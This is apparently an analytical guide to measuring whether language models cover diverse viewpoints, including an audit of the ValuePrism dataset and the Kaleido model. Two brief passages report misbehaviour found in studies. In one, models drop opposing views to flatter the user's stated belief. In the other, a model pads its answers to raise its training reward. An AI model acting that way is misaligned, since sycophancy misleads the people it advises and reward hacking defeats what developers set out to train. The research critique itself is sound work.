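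Someone therefore has to check each view before it enters the reference set. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues suggest polling people on which views are reasonable and setting a minimum level of support, or filtering out unreasonable views from the top down. A doctor can check the factual part of the allergy claim without a poll. Whether a promise outweighs the owner's health is a question of value, and a poll can show whether people consider both answers defensible. People may call a view unreasonable because they oppose it, so the team should record who rejected it and why.

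An answer can also state how much support each view has, so that it can mention a rare position without making it look common. However, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues note that language models were bad at expressing certainty. The answer needs to state public support separately from support by evidence, because most people can be wrong about a fact.

Counting the views in an answer automatically is also hard. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark that combines structured debates with Reddit discussions, found that models overestimate the number of viewpoints and misread concessions. In "a promise matters, but nobody should have to live with an allergy", a model might count the concession that a promise matters as a separate view. A judge that makes this mistake would credit a one-sided answer with covering both sides.

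### Comparing answers with crowd discussions

In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) took their reference views from about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and whether somebody behaved badly. Their method, PluralEval, breaks the comments into single opinions, groups similar ones, and summarises each group as a viewpoint. A language model then judges which of these viewpoints an answer contains.

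Coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed, because the models left out opposing views. Mundada and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If the dog's owner writes "I'm sure I did the right thing", the answer may omit the case for keeping the promise. A team that tests only neutrally worded questions would miss this, so it should add versions in which the user takes each side.

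In these tests the researchers asked the model for a set number of different opinions in one reply, such as ten. They therefore measured which views a model can list on request. An ordinary answer to someone seeking advice might contain far fewer views.

The judge is a weak point here too. Two people checked 100 of its decisions and agreed with 80%. Most of the errors were false matches, where the judge accepted an opinion on the same topic that made a subtly different point. If the judge had called half of the pairs matches, and nearly all 20 errors were false matches, then close to 40% of its matches were wrong. Mundada and colleagues reply that this leniency applies to every model, so comparisons still hold. But they hold only if the leniency is equally strong for all models, and an answer full of vague statements would probably benefit more than a precise one.

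A reviewer of the paper also objected that nobody had shown that higher scores match what people perceive as pluralism. The researchers answered that annotators would have to know all the views in the crowd to judge this. OvertonBench avoids this problem because each participant answers only about their own view, but it requires recruiting people for every question. Reddit supplies thousands of opinions for free, but its users are disproportionately male. The Reddit test also counts a view as unsupported if no commenter posted it, so low precision doesn't prove that a model invented views.

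### Training models to cover more views

Developers can use coverage as a training target as well as a test. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded small models for producing perspectives that matched a reference list. An answer could earn up to 1.5 points for coverage, 0.3 for keeping its perspectives distinct and 0.2 for correct formatting. A similarity model paired each perspective with at most one reference, so repeating a point in other words earned no extra points.

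Without the reward for distinctness, answers kept getting longer during training, while coverage stayed about the same. The researchers describe this as reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. With the distinctness reward, answer length levelled off.

Fu and colleagues call the references human perspectives, but they come from ValuePrism, where GPT-4 wrote the entries and people reviewed them. They also had a language model add perspectives until every situation had at least five, so if a situation has only two defensible sides, the training target contains padding. The reward also does not penalise an unsupported perspective if it is distinct from the others, and such a perspective might match a reference by luck.

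They tested the trained models on situations from the same source and on an adjusted version of OvertonBench. The first column of results shows how strongly the answers implied the reference perspectives, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the second shows coverage.

| Model | Situations from ValuePrism | Adjusted OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
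| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training helped on both tests, so the model probably learned something that applies to new questions. But it beat the much larger GPT-5.4 only on material like its training data, which suggests that part of the gain came from learning how ValuePrism phrases and selects values. The OvertonBench results aren't comparable with the original scores because the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than people or the original study's Gemini 2.5 Pro judge. Machine-written references and a machine judge also make the evaluation circular, as when models validate other models' labels.

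People with different views should rate the trained model's answers themselves and say, for each perspective it produced, whether they or anyone they know would defend it. If coverage rises and the share of perspectives that people defend stays the same, the training has worked. If that share falls, the model has learned to make its lists longer by adding perspectives that people don't defend.

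## A worked audit of the ValuePrism dataset and the Kaleido model

Fu and colleagues took their reference perspectives from ValuePrism, as did several other projects, so a weakness in the dataset can affect many results. It is also a good dataset to practise auditing because Sorensen and colleagues published their checks in unusual detail, including the unflattering results.

Users typed the 31,000 situations into the public demo of Delphi, a model that makes moral judgments. GPT-4 wrote the 218,000 entries between May and July 2023 for $1,043.80. It explained each entry in about a sentence and labelled its valence, meaning whether it supports the action, opposes it or could do either. Kaleido learned to predict relevance and valence, and to write and explain entries of its own.

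People often typed in what they thought would test a moral machine. The largest cluster in the dataset contains 732 situations about stealing bread out of hunger, and another contains 68 versions of the trolley problem. Good results on this dataset may not carry over to the problems people bring to a chatbot.

### Projects that use the dataset

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) treats the entries, which GPT-4 generated in 2023, as ground truth in two tests. One measures the share of the listed values that a model's answer reflects, and the other measures whether a model can classify a value as supporting or opposing an action. *VISPA* (2026) samples its evaluation data from the same test sets. Wu and Bodhwani accept a set of viewpoints as a reference for Overton pluralism only if people supplied or validated them. People didn't supply these entries, so the case for using them depends on the human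 validation.

When Fu and colleagues prepared the data for training, they found that at least one entry repeated another in 16,123 of 31,028 situations (52%). They used a language model to make the final decision on what counted as a repeat, and it matched human labels on 90.5% of 100 test pairs. Repeats inflate coverage scores just as splitting one viewpoint into several does. If a list contains respect for property as a value, a right and a duty, an answer that mentions property gets credit three times.

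*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) seems to use the name ValuePrism for a separate set of clinical cases, so a search for later work on the original dataset may also return that paper.

### What approval of a finished list shows

Three crowdworkers checked each entry for about 3,000 situations. All three marked 91% of the entries as good and 87% of the valence labels as correct. Individual annotators answered "good" 97% of the time. If they had done so without regard to the entry, all three would have agreed on

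$$0.97^3 = 0.913$$

of the entries, which is the published result. The unanimity therefore adds almost nothing to the 97%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.04, which means that when one annotator rejected an entry, another rejected it only about 7% of the time.

This could mean that nearly all the entries are fine and the rejections are mistakes, or that annotators approve almost anything that comes with a sensible explanation. The instructions asked whether somebody else could find the entry reasonable, and assured annotators that it was fine to find no bad examples. The researchers could have told these explanations apart by planting some entries from other situations.

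A later study gives some support to the first explanation. Crowdworkers in that study judged the valence labels and explanations of six systems. They accepted 93.1% of GPT-4's labels and 94.7% of its explanations, but only 72.3% and 75.9% of those from the smallest version of Kaleido. So crowdworkers do reject bad output when there is enough of it. The 91% is decent evidence that most entries are defensible considerations, but it doesn't show that people would have raised them unprompted.

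The finished list matters even more when annotators look for missing entries. They could tick a box and write in anything GPT-4 had left out, and they did so 0.35% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues conclude that people found it hard to think of missing values. But thinking of a new consideration is much harder after reading seven plausible ones, and filling in the box was extra work. People also tend to go along with a model's suggestions, as they did in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues.

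In another study of the same dataset, the researchers asked Americans whether they had any opinion or perspective that the list didn't represent, and 30% of the responses counted as "yes". That figure is probably too high, since many people wrote only "Yes" or something that didn't fit the categories. Still, 0.35% and 30% are too far apart to support any claim about how complete the lists are. Neither study asked people to write down what mattered to them before they saw GPT-4's answer.

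### Relevance to people and relevance to GPT-4

In the study of six systems, people also judged whether 698 entries from 100 situations were relevant. Pairs of annotators agreed 90.3% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.073. The two figures together reveal how often people said "relevant". Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement expected by chance:

$$p_e = \frac{p_o-\kappa}{1-\kappa} = \frac{0.903-0.073}{1-0.073} = 0.895$$

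If a share $q$ of the answers is "relevant", chance agreement is $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which equals 0.895 when $q$ is about 0.94. The same calculation gives 89.2% for correct explanations and 87.8% for correct valence labels. Both figures exactly match the averages of the six systems' published scores, so the method seems to work.

The prevalence problem recurs here because GPT-4 had listed each of the 698 entries for the situation it was shown with. Annotators saw too few irrelevant entries to tell from either figure whether they could identify them.

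Kaleido learned relevance from positive examples, which were entries GPT-4 had listed for a situation, and negative examples, which were entries it had listed for other situations. One published negative pairs "punctuality" with making a dinner that nobody else likes. A model can reject that pair because the topics don't match, without identifying what matters morally about the dinner. Some negatives are probably mislabeled. GPT-4 listed about seven entries per situation, out of more than 21,000 distinct entries in the dataset, so a general value such as well-being can easily be relevant to a situation where GPT-4 didn't list it.

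Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that this trains the model to predict what GPT-4 would list. To test whether its predictions match human judgment, they collected 18 answers for each entry and correlated Kaleido's relevance score with the share of people who called the entry relevant.

| Kaleido's size (parameters) | Accuracy on GPT-4-based relevance labels | Correlation with people's judgments |
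|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 66.0% | 0.28 |
| 220 million | 83.5% | 0.30 |
| 770 million | 87.2% | 0.31 |
| 3 billion | 88.4% | 0.30 |
| 11 billion | 89.1% | 0.25 |

The researchers read the correlations as evidence that the training task tracks human judgment, but it does so only weakly. Accuracy on the task rose by 23 points from the smallest model to the largest, while the correlation stayed about the same or fell slightly.

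Noise in people's answers explains part of the weak correlation. Kappa is usually a poor substitute for reliability, but this kappa of 0.073 was calculated from the same entries. If it is treated as the reliability of a single answer, the average of 18 answers has a reliability of about 0.59, and even a perfect model would reach a correlation of only about 0.77. Correcting for this noise raises the best result from 0.31 to about 0.40. The lack of irrelevant entries probably lowered the correlation further. The scores may be better at separating relevant entries from obviously irrelevant ones, but these data give little reason to use them to rank the considerations within a list.

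### The preference for Kaleido's lists

Sorensen and colleagues also report that people preferred Kaleido's lists to those of GPT-4, its teacher model. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) repeats that people preferred Kaleido's lists for their coverage and accuracy. Two annotators compared the lists for each of 200 situations. The table shows how often versions of the 3-billion-parameter system beat GPT-4, whose lists averaged 7.0 entries.

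| Version | Entries per list | Wins on accuracy | Wins on coverage | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short lists | 5.0 | 32.4% | 27.4% | 39.0% |
| Standard | 8.2 | 58.9% | 65.1% | 55.5% |
| Long lists | 11.1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 58.0% |
| No relevance filter | 11.2 | 64.3% | 81.4% | 51.9% |

The comparison doesn't show that Kaleido is more accurate than GPT-4, because annotators seem to have rewarded longer lists. Turning off the filter that removes irrelevant entries made Kaleido's lists longer and raised its accuracy wins from 58.9% to 64.3%, even though extra length should help with coverage rather than accuracy. Annotators also barely agreed with each other about accuracy, with a kappa of 0.052.

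The last two rows are a fairer comparison because the lists are about equally long. The filtered lists won somewhat more often on all three questions, which is modest evidence that the relevance scores help remove bad entries.

### The test for group differences

To find out whose values the dataset represents, Sorensen and colleagues recruited 613 people in the United States, aiming to include marginalised groups. Participants said whether they personally agreed with entries from 100 situations, and they agreed 81% of the time. Agreeing was easy because many entries hedge with phrases such as "some may argue". The researchers compared agreement and missing perspectives across eight demographic categories, using two kinds of analysis, and found no notable differences.

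That made 32 tests. With so many, one or two would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, and two did. Men were more likely to report a missing perspective ($p$ = 0.021), and straight people were less likely ($p$ = 0.029). Neither result is significant after correcting for 32 tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.0016. The correction reduces the risk of reporting false differences, but it also makes real ones harder to detect, so the lack of significant results is weak evidence that the groups are alike.

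To show that groups are alike, researchers have to decide beforehand which gap would be too small to matter, such as five percentage points, and then show that the true gap is probably smaller. The published figures don't include such a test. White participants agreed with 80.5% of entries and Hispanic participants with 76.8%. Based on the published standard errors, the true rate could be anywhere from 19 points higher for White participants to 12 points higher for Hispanic participants. Those standard errors look too large, though, because they match the formula for one yes/no answer per person, and each person gave about 50. A reanalysis of the data may show that some groups are alike. The demographic tables also cover at most 468 of the 613 participants.

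Average agreement can hide political disagreement about particular entries, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Among people who were shown the duty to protect life as a reason to help a fugitive in 1851 Pennsylvania, 16 of 17 liberals and 7 of 17 conservatives agreed. For the claim that giving things away for free may undermine personal responsibility, 4 of 16 liberals and 8 of 9 conservatives agreed. The researchers picked the largest gaps among 683 entries, and chance alone could produce one or two as large as the gap in the fugitive example. A multilevel model with a term for group and item would show whether the political differences are larger than chance would produce.

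Sorensen and colleagues point out that no one outside the United States took part. Existing data can't easily fill the gap. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a multi-country dataset, notes that the earlier PRISM dataset has only nine respondents from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil.

### Human rights and false balance

The researchers extracted 41 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and looked for each in the dataset. A model retrieved the 20 entries closest to each right, and the researchers decided whether any matched. They found matches for 40 of the 41 rights.

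The search understated the dataset's coverage in one case. The only right without a match covers interference with privacy, family, home and correspondence, but "right to privacy" appears among the paper's own examples from the dataset. Other matches are generous. The researchers matched the right to an international order in which everyone can enjoy their rights with "the right to freedom", and equal access to public service, which concerns government posts, with "right to access services".

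The dataset has about 4,600 distinct rights, and a right counts as covered if it appears once. Even a perfect score would therefore show only that every right checked appears somewhere in the dataset. It wouldn't show whether GPT-4 lists the right to a fair trial in situations where someone may be denied one.

To test for false balance, Sorensen and colleagues wrote ten clearly bad and ten clearly good actions. Kaleido generated no support for the bad ones and no opposition to the good ones. But a model that generated support for a quarter of all clearly bad actions would have about a 6% chance of passing all ten bad cases. Several cases also include the verdict in their wording, such as "killing someone without cause" and "breaking a promise without a good reason".

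The paper's ten randomly chosen outputs are more worrying. For high-fiving someone because their dog died, Kaleido listed compassion and gratitude as supporting the action. For showing a blind child a picture, it listed creativity, because the child could see the world "through new eyes". Its labels and explanations also conflict in places. Its explanation for gambling with one's boss was that this may show loyalty, but it labelled loyalty as opposing the action. Ten situations are too few to establish a rate, but they include contrived reasons that the 20 handwritten cases did not reveal.

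### Tests on other people's data

The ETHICS benchmark supplies human verdicts made without GPT-4. Kaleido averaged 43.7% across the benchmark's five sections, compared with 40.6% for ChatGPT and 24.2% for random guessing. The researchers call this a zero-shot test, meaning that Kaleido saw no examples of the task, but they tried up to ten question templates per section and kept the one that did best on 1,000 labelled training examples.

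The section of ETHICS on character traits is the most useful for judging the relevance scores. A model has to decide whether each of five traits fits a scenario, and gets credit only if it is right about all five. Using its relevance score, Kaleido did this for 33.1% of the scenarios, compared with 24.9% for ChatGPT and 8.2% for guessing. Most of the traits don't fit, so this section tests the scores on real negatives, which the study of 698 entries lacked. On the harder version, Kaleido scored 22.2% and ChatGPT 22.0%. ETHICS mostly contains scenarios on which people agreed, so it provides little evidence about situations where values conflict.

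An outside team got a less favourable result. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave models a target profile, such as high care and low authority, and had them choose the chatbot reply that fitted it best. Crowdworkers had labelled the replies' moral foundations. Kaleido did only marginally better than random choice, both on this dataset and on a second one about qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity.

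This is weak evidence against Kaleido. Adams and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which reached only 55% to 59% with a model of Kaleido's size. They also used only Kaleido's valence scores. If loyalty is irrelevant to a reply, the valence score for loyalty means little, and the relevance score is meant to identify such cases.

The last published test concerns controversy. Kaleido can combine its entries into one verdict by weighting each entry's valence by its relevance. Sorensen and colleagues measured the entropy of that verdict, which is highest when support and opposition are equally likely. Entropy was higher for MoralChoice's ambiguous dilemmas than for its clear ones, and higher for norms in *Social Chemistry 101* that workers thought divisive.

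The result shows that entropy carries some information about controversy, but two different situations produce the same entropy. Suppose two values are equally relevant. If Kaleido assigns a probability of nearly 1 to one value supporting the action and the other opposing it, the verdict is 50/50. If it assigns equal probabilities to support and opposition for each value, the verdict is also 50/50. Wu and Bodhwani warn that high entropy may reflect real disagreement or mere uncertainty. The test also compared extremes, leaving out norms that workers expected between 50% and 99% of people to accept. The *Social Chemistry 101* figures are workers' guesses about other people's opinions.

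### The audit table

| Kind of evidence | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entries are defensible | Present | Annotators approved nearly all of them, though nobody planted bad ones |
| Valence labels are correct | Present | All three annotators accepted 87%, and people rejected more of a weaker model's labels |
| Lists are complete | Weak | People saw the finished list first, and estimates of missing views range from 0.35% to 30% |
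| Entries within a list are distinct | Weak | About half the situations contain a repeat |
| Relevance scores match people's judgments | Weak | Correlations of 0.25 to 0.31, with few irrelevant entries to detect |
| Relevance scores reflect more than topic | Missing | Nobody compared them with a measure of topic alone |
| Outside criteria | Weak | Good results on parts of ETHICS, poor ones in *Steerable Pluralism* |
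| No false balance | Weak | Twenty easy cases, and contrived reasons in random outputs |
| High entropy means people disagree | Weak | Extreme cases only, and uncertainty looks the same |
| US groups agree equally | Weak | No test of equivalence, and averages can hide opposite gaps |
| Other countries | Missing | All participants lived in the United States |

On this evidence, a team can use ValuePrism for ideas about what might matter in a situation, but not yet as an answer key for what people think matters. Three studies would help most with the second use.

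1. **Ask people before showing them a list.** Ten people per situation write down what matters to them, for 200 situations that include everyday problems from outside the Delphi demo. Other people then rate a shuffled list of these considerations, GPT-4's entries and entries from unrelated situations, without knowing the sources. The results would show how much GPT-4 misses, how many of its entries nobody raises, and whether raters reject the planted ones. For the dog post, the study might reveal whether people think the grandfather should have had a say.

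2. **Test relevance on entries that share a topic.** Sorensen and colleagues show that health becomes relevant to "Leticia kisses Marco" when Marco is sick. A few hundred such pairs, with human judgments of both versions, would show whether Kaleido notices when one detail changes what matters. The team should run a simple measure of topic similarity on the same pairs. If it does as well as Kaleido, the relevance scores add little.

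3. **Repeat the first study in several countries.** Local participants should write in their own languages, and the researchers should set the largest unimportant gap in advance. If people's agreement rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 150 people per country would be enough to show that two countries' averages lie within five points of each other. Comparing individual entries takes more people, but it could reveal a duty that most people in one country list and GPT-4 never does.
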